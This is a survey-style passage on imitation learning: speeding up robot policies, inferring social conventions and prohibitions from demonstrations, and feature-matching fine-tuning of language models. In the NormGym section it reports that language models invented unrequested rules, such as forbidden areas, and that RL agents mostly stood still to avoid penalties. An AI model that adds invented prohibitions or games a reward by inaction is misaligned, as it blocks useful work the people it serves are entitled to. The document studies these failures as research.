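*SAIL* (Ranawaka Arachchige, Chen and colleagues, 2025) leaves the recordings at their original speed and runs the robot faster. Its policy predicts the positions the robot reached during the demonstrations instead of those the operator commanded, and a stiffer controller follows the predicted positions. The robot slows down when the path becomes complicated or the gripper is about to open or close. Computing time also limits its speed. If a new plan takes 0.2 seconds to compute and supplies eight new actions, each action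 must last at least 0.025 seconds, or the robot runs out of actions and stops.

*AdaTempo* (Cao, Niu and colleagues, 2026) uses dynamic time warping to align the demonstrations, then speeds up the phases that most operators performed relatively quickly. *EgoSpeedUp* (Oh, Domae and Yagi, 2026) takes the pace of each phase from videos of people doing the task by hand. *RePace* (Lee, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to compare what each possible speed would remove from each short window of a recording.

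| Study | Tasks | Success at original speed | Success when accelerated | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | 11 simulated | 70% | 74% | 2.1× |
| Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues | 5 simulated | 90% | 90% | 2.8× |
| Cao and colleagues | 6 real | 58% | 78% | 2.0× |
| Oh and colleagues | 2 real | 57.5% | 82.5% | 1.6× |
| Lee and colleagues | 40 simulated | 97% | 92% | 1.6× |

The first row is for ACT, a widely used action-chunking policy, and gives the averages of the eleven success rates that Guo and colleagues list. Their own averages, 77% and 82%, seem to come from dividing the totals by ten. Ranawaka Arachchige and colleagues also ran seven real tasks, ten times each, at 1.8 to 3.3 times the demonstrated speed. Their system succeeded on 69% of the runs, against 49% for a policy that ran at a fixed high speed. They did not test a policy at normal speed. The largest speed-up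 was for wiping a board, where their system succeeded seven times out of ten, two fewer than the fixed-speed policy.

To explain why a faster robot succeeds more often, Guo and colleagues suggest that a shorter run has fewer decisions in which errors can compound, and that each step contains a larger movement, which is easier to learn. Speed also helps when a task has a deadline. In the tests by Cao and colleagues, 27 of the 35 additional successes came from picking objects off a fast conveyor belt, where the original policy was usually too slow. On the other five tasks, success rose only from 69% to 74%.

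The earlier methods did less well in the comparison by Lee and colleagues. The original policy succeeded on 97% of runs, which left little room for improvement. Success fell to 82% with DemoSpeedup, 79% with VOLT and 85% when the speed was doubled everywhere. The speed-ups in the table count only successful runs. When Lee and colleagues included the time lost to failures, DemoSpeedup needed 7% more steps per success than the original policy and VOLT needed 12% more, while RePace needed 20% fewer. They had to adapt the other methods to their own robot policy, which may have put those methods at a disadvantage. Still, acceleration seems to help most where the original policy is slow and unreliable, and speeding up a policy that already works well is likely to lower its success rate.

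### Copying the pace

Pace has two parts, the overall speed and how the expert divides time between phases. This division is much more consistent between people than the overall speed. Cao and colleagues had three operators each record 20 demonstrations of the conveyor task, and ranked the phases of each demonstration from slowest to fastest. The three operators' rankings had correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. This suggests that the division of time reflects the task more than the person, although all three used the same equipment and may have picked up the same habits from it.

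Experiments by Oh and colleagues show why one speed doesn't suit every task. Their robot straightened a rope, which goes better with a quick swing, and moved a small tower of blocks that could topple. With the pace taken from human videos, the robot ran 2.63 times as fast on the rope but only 1.12 times as fast on the blocks, and it succeeded more often on both. Using a single speed for the whole task instead of one for each phase lowered the success rate by 17.5 percentage points.

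The method transfers the relative tempo but not the human's pace in seconds, because it compares the number of recorded frames in each phase. The robot's recordings had about 20 frames per second and the human videos about 10, so a phase that took both the robot and the human two seconds gets a target speed-up of 2.

To add pace to a reward such as ORCA, an engineer can measure how many seconds the expert took to get from one subgoal to the next, $m_j$, and how many the learner took, $n_j$. When the learner reaches subgoal $j$, the reward falls by

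$$\beta\left(\ln\frac{n_j}{m_j}\right)^2,$$

where $\beta$ sets how much pace matters. Taking twice as long costs the same as taking half as long, $0.48\beta$ in both cases. If only the relative tempo matters, the engineer can divide each duration by the length of its own run before comparing them, and apply the penalty at the end.

This works only if the subgoals are few and distinct enough for the arrival times to be reliable. The learner's state must also include the time since the last subgoal. The engineer should give the ORCA reward once, at the end of the run, because otherwise the learner gains up to 0.729 for every step it saves, which may outweigh the penalty.

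A policy can also take pace as an input, so that someone can set it later. In *TempoVLA*, Jing, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy on recordings replayed at seven speeds and stated the speed in the written instruction. The table shows its results on 40 simulated tasks.

| Requested speed | Actual speed | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5× | 0.52× | 95.0% |
| 1× | 1× | 96.9% |
| 1.5× | 1.37× | 97.3% |
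| 2× | 1.58× | 89.4% |

When asked to slow down, the policy closely matches the requested speed, but it falls short of high requested speeds, partly because the controller can't keep up with such large movements and partly because the robot needs extra steps to correct its mistakes. An engineer who needs a particular speed should therefore measure it in rollouts instead of relying on the requested value.

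## Learning conventions from demonstrations

A robot that moves slightly slower than requested is still useful, whereas a car that keeps to the correct side of the road only 80% of the time is dangerous.

Conventions leave little room for error, and recordings contain little information about them. Because conventions are arbitrary, a learner can't work them out from the task, and the best action depends on what other people do. Game theorists describe a convention as one of several possible equilibria, which are sets of strategies where nobody gains by changing only their own. If everyone else keeps left, keeping left is best, and the same is true of the right. People who follow a convention rarely break it, so their recordings contain few violations and few of the reactions that violations would cause. If nobody in the recordings uses the left door, it may be off limits or just further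 away.

### Inferring a prohibition from a detour

One way to tell whether the left door is forbidden or just inconvenient is to check whether it would have saved the expert time. If it would have, and she still never used it, something probably stopped her. Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this idea into a calculation in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume the engineer already knows the expert's ordinary reward, such as a preference for short paths, and use Ziebart and colleagues' maximum entropy model to predict which paths she would take.

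Suppose two paths lead to an exit, one of 6 steps and one of 10. Each step costs one point, so under this model the probability of a path is proportional to $e^{-\text{length}}$. If both are allowed, the probability of taking the long one is

$$\frac{e^{-10}}{e^{-6}+e^{-10}} \approx 0.018.$$

The probability of taking the long path all five times is $0.018^5$, or about 2 in a billion. If a rule forbids the short path, only the long one is left and the probability is 1. Five detours are therefore about 500 million times more likely with the rule than without it.

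Let $q$ be the share of runs that a prohibition would rule out if people behaved as the model predicts without it. If all $N$ demonstrations comply with the prohibition, adding it to the model multiplies their probability by $1/(1-q)^N$. The most likely prohibition is therefore the one that rules out the largest share of the predicted runs without ruling out any of the demonstrations.

Taken literally, this would forbid everything missing from the recordings. Scobee and Sastry therefore consider only candidates that forbid a single state, action or feature. Their algorithm adds the candidate with the largest $q$, recalculates, and stops when the next candidate would barely improve the fit.

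In a simulated grid with 100 demonstrations, the algorithm found rules of all three types but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. The goal lay to the right, so demonstrators would rarely have made that move even without the ban, and demonstrations can't reveal a rule against something nobody wants to do.

After learning the reward from walks across the empty floor, the researchers also recorded 16 volunteers walking around an obstacle. The algorithm detected the obstacle but missed some of the cells the obstacle covered and wrongly marked three others as forbidden. It would not distinguish an obstacle from a convention, because it infers that people avoid a place but not whether they would mind a robot going there.

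If even one person takes the short path, the prohibition has a probability of zero, however many others took the detour. An engineer can avoid this by allowing exceptions. If people follow the rule 95% of the time, five detours and one shortcut have a probability of about 0.04, which is still about 20 million times higher than without the rule.

### When the detour was a matter of taste

The long path may pass a garden. If the view is worth six steps to the expert, the 10-step path feels like 4 steps, and she takes it 88% of the time. The probability of five detours in a row is then 0.53. The detours are less than twice as likely under the prohibition as under the garden explanation, so the conclusion depends mostly on which explanation was more plausible beforehand.

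*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that different combinations of rewards and constraints can explain the same demonstrations. Algorithms usually avoid this ambiguity by assuming that the reward is known and looking for the smallest set of constraints that fits the demonstrations. If the assumed reward omits one of the demonstrator's preferences, the algorithm can then mistake that preference for a constraint.

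Recordings of different people help distinguish a rule from a personal taste. If one person in ten likes gardens that much, the probability is 1 in 10 that a given person does, but 1 in 100,000 that five different people all do. Five detours are therefore stronger evidence of a rule when five different people make them. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) groups the recordings by type of expert, learns separate reward weights for each group, and infers the constraints that all groups share, although a taste that everyone shares would still look like a rule.

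A longer detour would also help distinguish the two explanations. If the long path took 20 steps, an expert who valued the garden at six steps would take that path only about 3 times in 10,000, whereas an expert obeying a prohibition would still take it.

### Forbidden areas in larger problems

*Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Anwar and colleagues, 2020) builds on Scobee and Sastry's formulation but replaces the list of candidate constraints with a neural network that rates how permissible each state and action is. Training alternates between finding a good policy under the current ratings and adjusting the ratings to make the demonstrations more likely. The policy has to act in the environment during training, and it may break the unknown rule there.

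Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, replace this practice with simulation. They fit a model of the environment to the expert's recordings, make small random changes to the expert's actions, and simulate the results. Some of these alternatives get a higher reward than the expert did. If the model is accurate and the expert got the highest reward the rules allow, each of those alternatives must break a rule somewhere. The researchers then train a network to rate the expert's behaviour as permitted and the higher-reward alternatives as forbidden.

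In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the inferred and true forbidden areas averaged 0.71 out of 1. The best earlier method reached 0.43, even though it also had recordings that could contain violations. The test marked 15% of each maze as forbidden for every method, so it measured how well a method located the forbidden areas more than how well it estimated their size. On five simulated robots, policies trained with the new method's constraints broke the hidden rule 35% to 97% less often than policies trained with the earlier method's constraints.

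The main version needs a known reward and treats every missed opportunity for reward as evidence of a rule, so it would infer false rules from an expert who was clumsy or who loved gardens. The tests also included no other agents, and the hidden rules concerned only the robot's own state.

Failed runs can provide evidence that compliant runs lack. *A Simple Approach to Constraint-Aware Imitation Learning with Application to Autonomous Racing* (Cao, Joa and Borrelli, 2025) treats the states in successful runs as safe, and those in failed runs as unsafe unless safe states surround them. The policy learns to imitate the expert and stay among the safe states. Unlike ordinary cloning, training therefore penalizes an error towards the edge of the track more than an equal error away from it. The method can teach a convention only if someone records breaches of it as failures.

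### Choosing one convention among many

A learner that can practise in a simulator may already be able to do the task and only need to know which convention people use. Self-play, in which several learners practise together, will usually find some convention, but it may be the wrong one. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2018), in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, use a few observations to steer self-play towards the convention of the group that the learner will join. Each learner $i$ maximises

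$$J_i(\pi) + \lambda\sum_{(s,a)\in D_i}\log \pi_i(a\mid s),$$

where $J_i$ is its expected reward when playing with the other learners, $D_i$ contains the observed actions for its role, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the observations.

The observations only have to start the learners close enough to one equilibrium for learning to take them there. Suppose eleven drivers each pick a side of the road at random, and every day all of them adopt the side that most of them used the day before. The probability that they end up on the left is 50%. If observations make four of them start on the left, only two of the other seven have to start there by chance, and the probability rises to 94%. Lerer and Peysakhovich proved that observed starting actions can widen the range of starting points that lead to the right convention, for games in which following a convention becomes more attractive as others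 follow it more closely.

They tested the method in three simulated games:

- **Traffic.** Ten agents drove around a grid, earning 1 point for each destination and losing 5 for each collision. Self-play produced left-hand driving in some runs and right-hand driving in others. Twenty observations, two for each agent, were enough to select the right side, though far too few for cloning to produce a competent driver.
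- **Language.** A speaker used one of 20 symbols to tell a listener which of three landmarks to approach, which allows at least 6,840 incompatible languages. Cloning was enough for the speaker, who only had to link each landmark to a symbol. It failed badly for the listener, who also had to navigate, but self-play with a fairly small number of observations worked.
- **Hunting.** Two agents could each collect plants worth 1 point or catch a stag together for 5 points each. Self-play alone never led to joint hunting, because hunting pays nothing until the partner hunts too. With a moderate number of observations of hunters, it often did.

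*Adversarially Guided Self-Play for Adopting Social Conventions* (2020) adds that starting self-play from a model already trained on the observations can only improve the chance of reaching the right convention.

The observed players were other trained agents, not people. The method assumes that the group has settled on one equilibrium, but human groups often mix conventions and make mistakes.

#### Partners in Overcooked and Hanabi

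In *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll and colleagues tested agents with human partners in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. Agents trained by self-play did well with copies of themselves but much worse with people. Agents trained with a partner model that had learned to imitate human players usually did better with people.

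Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own and share a limited supply of hints. Good teams rely on conventions about what a hint implies. Hu, Wu and colleagues, in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (2022), looked for better moves while staying close to those that people make. A standard way to do this gives each action a probability proportional to

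$$\pi_{\text{human}}(a\mid s)\,e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

where $Q$ is the action's estimated value and $\lambda$ sets how strongly human habits count.

Suppose people give one hint 95% of the time and another 5%, and $\lambda=1$. If the rarer hint is worth 0.1 points more, the agent still gives the usual one 94% of the time, but if the rarer hint is worth 5 points more, that falls to 11%. The agent therefore keeps habits that lose few points, as most conventions do, and drops blunders. In tests with a varied group of human players, Hu and colleagues' agent did better than human experts did with the same group.

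Better cloning can also help. *Inner Speech as Behavior Guides* (Trivedi, Sharma and Parkes, 2026) gives a cloned policy a short internal description of its current intention. The policy updates this description at intervals, based on its recent history. In Overcooked, these agents earned higher shared rewards than other cloned policies, but their partners were models of people rather than real people.

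### Learning from sanctions

All of these methods need a simulator, a known reward or recordings of the right convention. A newcomer to a workplace has none of these, but can watch other people and notice when someone objects. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can learn this way.

The test has 50 arbitrary rules, so a model can't rely on conventions it encountered in training. Twelve restrict where agents may go, for instance by banning one door. Eleven concern procedure, such as never moving on two turns in a row. Sixteen specify the shape of a queue, and eleven allocate shared resources, for instance by giving each of three social groups its own door. An agent can physically break any rule, but a red cross visible to everyone then marks the agent for one step.

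The newcomer spends 200 steps running its own errands in a simulated café with other agents, at least one of which ignores the rule. After every step, it writes down what it thinks the rule is. It then relies on its final belief, which it can no longer revise, in three new episodes in the café and three in a different building, such as a library or a bank. The shortest route always breaks the rule. "Joint success" means finishing both parts of the errand without ever breaking the rule.

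| Success in % | Access | Procedure | Queues | Allocation | All, café | All, new building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 69.4 | 48.5 | 66.7 | 30.3 | 55.3 | 51.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 69.4 | 45.5 | 20.8 | 48.5 | 44.0 | 40.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.1 | 0.0 | 37.5 | 15.2 | 24.0 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 100.0 | 84.8 | 91.7 | 84.8 | 90.7 | 88.7 |
| Best human run | 100.0 | 100.0 | 88.0 | 67.0 | 88.0 | 88.0 |

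Most of the difficulty lies in finding the rule, since GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about twice as often when told the rule. Four smaller open models reached at most 3.3% in the café. Networks trained from scratch by reinforcement learning, with a million steps of practice on each rule, reached at most 12.7%. These networks waited on about 55% of steps, probably because standing still avoids the penalty for a violation.

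The human figure in the table counts only the best of about four attempts at each rule, so it shows that the rules are learnable but not how well people do on average. Fifty people each tried two rules from a random set of 25.

#### Little learning from other people's behaviour

The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations, and hardly at all after compliant behaviour. Even an ideal learner would learn less from one ordinary move than from one sanction, because an ordinary move rules out few possible rules. But the models also failed to combine the evidence from many ordinary moves. GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that agents must not move within six cells of a member of another group. From step 40 to step 96, other agents made 173 moves that broke this supposed rule, and none was sanctioned. The model revised this belief only after it received a sanction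 itself. Human participants mostly reported relying on what they saw others do, or on others' violations and their own equally.

These models learned least from compliant behaviour, so showing a model compliant demonstrations may be a poor way to teach it conventions. Beliefs improved quickly early in the test but mostly stopped improving after about 50 steps, although violations continued.

#### Irrelevant habits and invented rules

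Li and colleagues also tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol was just copying the other agents. They took eight rules on which it had succeeded every time and gave all the other agents an extra habit unrelated to the rule, either leaving by the same door or pausing after each move. The model still succeeded every time on six of the rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the other two, which both banned a door. On one of these, it interpreted the pauses as a sign of queueing and giving way, and missed the ban. The test included only rules on which the model had already succeeded every time, so habits may cause more trouble with rules it has learned less well.

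The models also invented rules. Of the separate rules in Claude Opus 5's final beliefs, 43% had no basis in the true rule and another 29% repeated the task instructions. For one queue, the model described the shape correctly but added a compulsory exit route and forbidden areas. An invented prohibition may do no harm in a short test, but it could make a robot avoid useful routes for months.

#### What to train on

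Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17 to see whether training helps. They compared four exercises: picking the rule from a list, choosing a permitted action, judging whether another agent's move breaks the rule, and a mixture of acting and judging.

| Exercise | Accuracy on the exercise, before and after | Joint success | Errands completed |
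|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Picking the rule | 16.6% → 47.0% | 3.9% | 33.3% |
| Choosing an action | 26.0% → 55.7% | 2.0% | 43.1% |
| Judging others | 53.4% → 79.9% | 0.0% | 23.5% |
| Acting and judging | 39.7% → 70.2% | 13.7% | 44.1% |

The models learned the exercises, but little of that learning carried over to the full test. The test had 51 episodes, three for each of 17 rules, so 13.7% is seven successes and 2.0% is one. The mixture's advantage is therefore promising but uncertain. The model trained only on judging was also at a disadvantage, because it skipped an initial round of training on successful runs that the others received. Even after training, the models hardly changed their beliefs in response to other agents' behaviour.

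### Who goes first at a crossing

NormGym gives immediate and unmistakable feedback, but on a real street a pedestrian and a driver have a few seconds to settle who goes first, and they may never learn what the other thought. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied this situation in *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human—AI coordination*, with 96 people who played 3,456 short games against each other. One player controlled a pedestrian and the other a car, and each could only change speed. Both started with 50 points and lost points for changing speed, and the first to cross won another 50. A collision wiped out both scores and took 100 points from the driver and 150 from the pedestrian.

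By comparing games with high and low combined scores, the researchers identified three features of good coordination:

- **The outcome becomes predictable early.** A network predicts the chances of the pedestrian going first, the car going first and a collision. Their entropy, $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$, is 1.58 bits when all three are equally likely and 0.57 when one has a probability of 0.9 and the others 0.05 each. In the best games it fell quickly.
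- **One player claims priority and the other yields.** An angle between 0° (selfish) and 90° (altruistic) describes how each player trades off their own progress against the other's. In good games the two angles soon added up to about 90°.
- **The player with the advantage tends to go first.** A shorter distance or a higher starting speed gives an advantage, and so does the car's smaller penalty for a collision.

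The researchers wrote these principles into the instructions of a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and trained a small, fast network to copy its decisions. In games with 24 new participants, the agent and its partner together scored nearly four times as much as with a network based on the plain task description, and 43% more than pairs of people had. The fourfold gain reflects the weakness of the plain instructions as much as the strength of the principles. Instructions that only put avoiding collisions ahead of going first did much better than the plain ones, and the three principles scored 12% higher than those.

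The rule about advantage mattered most clearly when each agent played a copy of itself. Two identical agents need a difference in their situations to decide who yields, and without one they may both wait or both go.

Yang and colleagues also trained four agents to imitate the human games, and none matched the agent with explicit principles. The agent trained only on the best games did worse than those trained on a wider range, probably because it never saw anyone recover from a bad start. This evidence doesn't fully support the researchers' conclusion that imitating trajectories can't recover the logic of human coordination. The imitators played only other agents, not people, and even a perfect copy of human players should score like a human. Score is also a poor measure of whether an agent follows a convention that people recognise.

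### What demonstrations can settle

Demonstrations alone can be enough to identify which of several workable conventions people use, if the learner can already do the task and practise safely. They can also reveal a prohibition when the experts gave up something to comply and the engineer knows what they would otherwise have wanted. It's best to record several people, and to include situations where following the supposed rule requires an unusually large sacrifice.

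Demonstrations can't show how people would react to something that no expert ever did. This matters most when the learner has options that the experts lacked. A delivery robot might fit through a gap beneath a counter that no member of staff has used, and recordings of the staff wouldn't show whether customers mind. The engineer can ask the customers, or run a supervised trial and record their reactions along with the robot's movements. Existing recordings may also contain a few violations of conventions. These are more useful if the engineer keeps what happened next, such as a horn, a complaint or somebody stepping back, instead of deleting the run as a bad example.

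## Matching features of text in language models

Supervised fine-tuning of a language model is behaviour cloning with tokens as actions, under almost ideal conditions. A written text includes everything the policy will later receive as input, and the model can use all of the text that fits in its context, so it has the memory that the pianist's clone lacked.

Equal weighting and drift remain, since the loss counts every token equally and the model never continues its own text in training.

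### Properties that no single token has

A letter of 600 tokens contains one decision to stop. Formatting depends on a few tokens, such as those that open a heading or a list. Rhythm is how sentence lengths vary over a page. Register, or degree of formality, depends on how often a writer uses pronouns, contractions and abstract nouns, so a single pronoun doesn't make a text formal or informal.

Suppose a writer opens 2% of sentences with a participle, as in "Leaning on the gate, she waited", and a model does so in 6%. Readers will notice the habit after a few pages. But it raises the model's loss by only 0.019 per sentence, or less than 0.001 per token if sentences have 25 tokens, so training does little to remove it. The habit can also grow as the model writes, because each such sentence becomes part of the context for the next.

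*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues, 2026) describes an older test for this kind of drift, which measures how uncertain a model is about each new token as the text it generates gets longer. The uncertainty would stay level if the model's text were statistically identical to human text, but in practice it rises, even in models that predict human text well.

### How model prose differs from human prose

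*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Llama 3 write denser, more academic prose than people do, even when the prompt is fiction or a television script. The researchers gave each model about 500 words of a human text, asked for the next 500 in the same style, and compared the result with what the human wrote next. Models trained to follow instructions used participial clauses at two to five times the human rate, and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction", at 1.5 to 2 times the human rate. Versions of Llama 3 without instruction training came much closer to the human rates.

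Essays show a similar shift. According to *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026), essays written with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. Even when asked to make minimal edits, models cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, while people revising an essay typically changed the frequency of each part of speech by less than 5%.

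Model prose also varies less than human prose. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that model texts had a smaller vocabulary and less varied phrasing. The words "one of the most" appeared 2,787 times in its larger collection of model texts and 870 times in the human one. *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text* compared news articles by journalists with articles by six earlier models. The models' sentences varied less in length, with more of 10 to 30 tokens and fewer long ones.

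A test of content alone would miss these differences. Zhivar Sourati and colleagues analysed more than 880,000 texts and found that language models make writing styles more alike without changing the overall meaning, according to a summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

### Energy-based fine-tuning

Jelassi and colleagues propose to compare short stretches of text instead of single tokens. Their method, energy-based fine-tuning, minimises

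$$L_{\text{FM}} = \mathbb{E}_{c}\left\|\;\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p_\theta}\left[\phi(c,\hat y)\right]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p}\left[\phi(c,y)\right]\;\right\|^2,$$

where $c$ is a context, $y$ a human continuation, $\hat y$ a continuation by the model, and $\phi$ a list of features. The loss is zero when the model's average features equal the human average in every context. This is stricter than apprenticeship learning, which compares one average over all runs.

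A training text usually contains only one human continuation of each context, so the human average is unknown. The researchers therefore measure the squared distance between the model's average and that one continuation. On average, this equals the squared distance to the human average plus a constant that reflects how much human continuations vary, which training can't change. Suppose people continue a sentence in two equally common ways, with features (1, 0) and (0, 1). A model that does the same has an average measured loss of 0.5, while a model that always chooses the first way has an average loss of 1. The loss is therefore lower when the model keeps the variety.

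One round of training works as follows:

1. Split a training text into a context and the tokens that follow it. The next eight tokens are the reference (four in the translation experiments).
2. Sample four continuations of the same length from the model.
3. Run the context and each continuation through a frozen copy of the original model. The features are the copy's internal activations at the last token, taken a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers.
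4. Give each continuation a reward.
5. Raise the probability of continuations with higher rewards than the others, and lower the probability of the rest.

A masking technique lets the model continue many contexts from one text at the same time. A text of 1,024 tokens supplies 127 contexts, eight tokens apart.

#### The reward

With $n$ samples, sample $j$ earns

$$r_j = \underbrace{2\,\phi_j\cdot\phi_{\text{ref}}}_{\text{alignment}} \;-\; \underbrace{\frac{2}{n-1}\sum_{k\neq j}\phi_j\cdot\phi_k}_{\text{diversity}}.$$

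The alignment term is high when a sample resembles the reference, and the diversity term lowers the reward of a sample that resembles the other samples. With two samples, two features and a reference of (1, 0), the rewards are:

| First sample | Second sample | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 − 0 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | 0 − 2 = −2 | 0 − 2 = −2 |

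In the first row, training makes the first sample more likely. In the second row, both samples already equal the reference, so the rewards don't change the model further. Without the diversity term, both would get a reward of 2, and the model would learn to repeat the most typical continuation, even where people's continuations vary.

The formula is the same as $2\,\phi_j\cdot(\phi_{\text{ref}}-\bar\phi)$, where $\bar\phi$ is the average of the other samples. Successor feature matching also multiplies features by the gap between expert and learner. Neither method requires training a discriminator to calculate the reward.

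#### Whitening and the cross-entropy term

Some activations are much larger than others, and many nearly duplicate one another, so a few of them could dominate the loss. Whitening corrects this by multiplying each feature vector by $\hat\Sigma^{-1/2}$, where $\hat\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi_j\phi_j^{\top}$ over the samples. With so few samples, $\hat\Sigma$ has no ordinary inverse, so the method uses a pseudoinverse. Whitening also shrinks the reference's features, because four samples span a tiny part of a space with thousands of dimensions. The researchers therefore scale the vectors in the alignment term to length 1. The rewards in the table stay the same.

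The appendix proves that whitening from four samples makes samples with different features exactly perpendicular, provided no sample's features are a combination of the others'. The diversity term is then zero unless two samples are identical, so it penalises exact repetition but not similar phrasings of one idea.

The engineer can add the ordinary token loss, called cross-entropy, with a weight $\gamma$:

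$$L = L_{\text{FM}} + \gamma L_{\text{CE}}.$$

The two terms need not conflict, since a model that matched human text exactly would minimise both. The method's name comes from a variant that also penalises departures from the original model. In this variant, the solution multiplies the original probability of each text by an exponential of that text's weighted features, much as maximum entropy does for paths. The experiments did not use this penalty.

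### Results on code and translation

Jelassi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 100,000 programming questions with solutions and Llama 3.2-1B on 100,000 pairs of translated sentences. They compared their method with supervised fine-tuning and with reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards, which scores complete answers automatically. For code, the reward was whether the answer passed all its unit tests. For translation, it was BLEU, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference translation. The table shows each method's best results. COMET is a learned measure of translation quality.

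| | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Verifiable rewards | Energy-based fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding problems solved, one attempt | 48.4% | 48.3% | 53.5% | 54.8% |
| Coding problems solved, 16 attempts | 71.5% | 72.8% | 75.2% | 77.1% |
| Coding, cross-entropy | 0.338 | 0.289 | 0.774 | 0.207 |
| Coding, feature loss | 0.361 | 0.315 | 0.442 | 0.258 |
| Translation, COMET | 0.644 | 0.717 | 0.697 | 0.725 |
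| Translation, cross-entropy | 1.870 | 1.782 | 2.454 | 1.670 |
| Translation, feature loss | 0.637 | 0.690 | 0.641 | 0.578 |

In coding, energy-based fine-tuning did slightly better than reinforcement learning without running any tests during training. It also had the lowest cross-entropy on held-out text, at 0.207. This means the model gave the correct next token a probability of 81% (a geometric average), compared with 75% after supervised fine-tuning and 46% after reinforcement learning.

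Supervised fine-tuning surprisingly had a higher cross-entropy than energy-based fine-tuning, even though it minimises cross-entropy directly. Jelassi and colleagues point out that the whitened loss approximates the $\chi^2$ difference between model and human text, which is about twice the Kullback-Leibler divergence when the two are close. This explains why matching features should lower the cross-entropy, but not why it should do so better than direct training. The advantage also disappeared on 40,000 samples of raw Python code, where the two methods had almost the same cross-entropy (0.499 and 0.501) and feature loss (0.320 and 0.321). Energy-based fine-tuning still solved more problems in one attempt (54.8%) than supervised fine-tuning (50.4%).

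Reinforcement learning helped the model solve more problems but more than doubled its cross-entropy for code, which means it became much worse at predicting human solutions. Starting from a model with one round of supervised fine-tuning made the increase smaller, but the cross-entropy was still 0.389, above the original model's. These runs had no penalty for departing from the original model, and such a penalty might have prevented some of the increase.

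Energy-based fine-tuning's advantage in translation came mostly from one test, on Reddit comments full of typos and slang, where it scored 0.737 and supervised fine-tuning scored 0.703. On news and general text, energy-based fine-tuning scored 0.740 and supervised fine-tuning 0.747, but a preliminary round of supervised fine-tuning raised the energy-based score to 0.753. The two methods were practically equal on film subtitles.

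### What the gains depend on

The two changes that hurt performance most were removing the whitening and averaging the activations over all tokens instead of using the last one. Replacing the frozen copy's weights with random numbers did only modest harm, and using a larger frozen model with 7 billion parameters brought no clear improvement. The gain may therefore come more from training on the model's own samples than from the particular features. If so, the method may not be especially sensitive to style.

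Raising $\gamma$ from 0 to 0.1 lowered the cross-entropy for code from about 0.25 to 0.21 but barely changed the share of problems solved. When the researchers halved the diversity term or removed it and also set $\gamma$ to zero, the cross-entropy rose during training.

The improvement carried over to larger models. On HumanEval, a set of Python problems, the share solved in one attempt rose from 35% to 49% with 1.5 billion parameters, from 37% to 60% with 3 billion and from 55% to 69% with 7 billion, the largest size tested. However, one pass through the programming questions took about 36 hours, compared with half an hour for supervised fine-tuning.

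The main limitation for matching style is that the samples are only eight tokens long, or about six words, so the model never gets far from human text during training. The feature loss did stay lower for continuations much longer than eight tokens, which suggests that some of the benefit lasts. But sentence rhythm and the length of an answer develop over hundreds of tokens. To match them, an engineer would need samples long enough to contain several sentences, and could add features such as the length of each sentence.

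Jelassi and colleagues judged style only by reading sample outputs. Their model's code was self-contained and its translations were clean single sentences. After reinforcement learning, the code sometimes included explanations that stopped it from running, and some translations ended with lists of other languages. These examples concern formatting, and the researchers did not measure register, rhythm or resemblance to a particular author.

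### Training a judge on expert text

Other methods learn a reward from expert text, as adversarial imitation does for movement. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) trains one language model in two roles, policy and critic. The policy reasons about a question and writes an answer. The critic compares that answer with an expert's and either picks the one it thinks is the expert's or calls a tie. The critic gets 1 point for a correct choice, and the policy gets 1 point if the critic picks the policy's answer. Both get part of a point for a tie.

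The tie option matters when the policy becomes good, because a critic that can't tell the answers apart would otherwise have to guess, giving the policy random rewards. In one setting, a tie earned the critic 0.55 points, so its best strategy was to call a tie unless it was more than 55% sure.

The method, called RARO, did much better than supervised fine-tuning on the same expert answers:

| | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Verifiable rewards |
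|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle (1.5 billion parameters) | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, general mathematics (7 billion) | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poems preferred to the expert's (7 billion) | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

On DeepMath with a smaller model, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 38.6% without ties, and to 36.9% when the critic judged one answer at a time. GPT-5 judged the poems on literary quality and how well they followed the prompt. A poem can win that comparison without sounding like the poet the model was trained on, so the 25% measures quality more than imitation.

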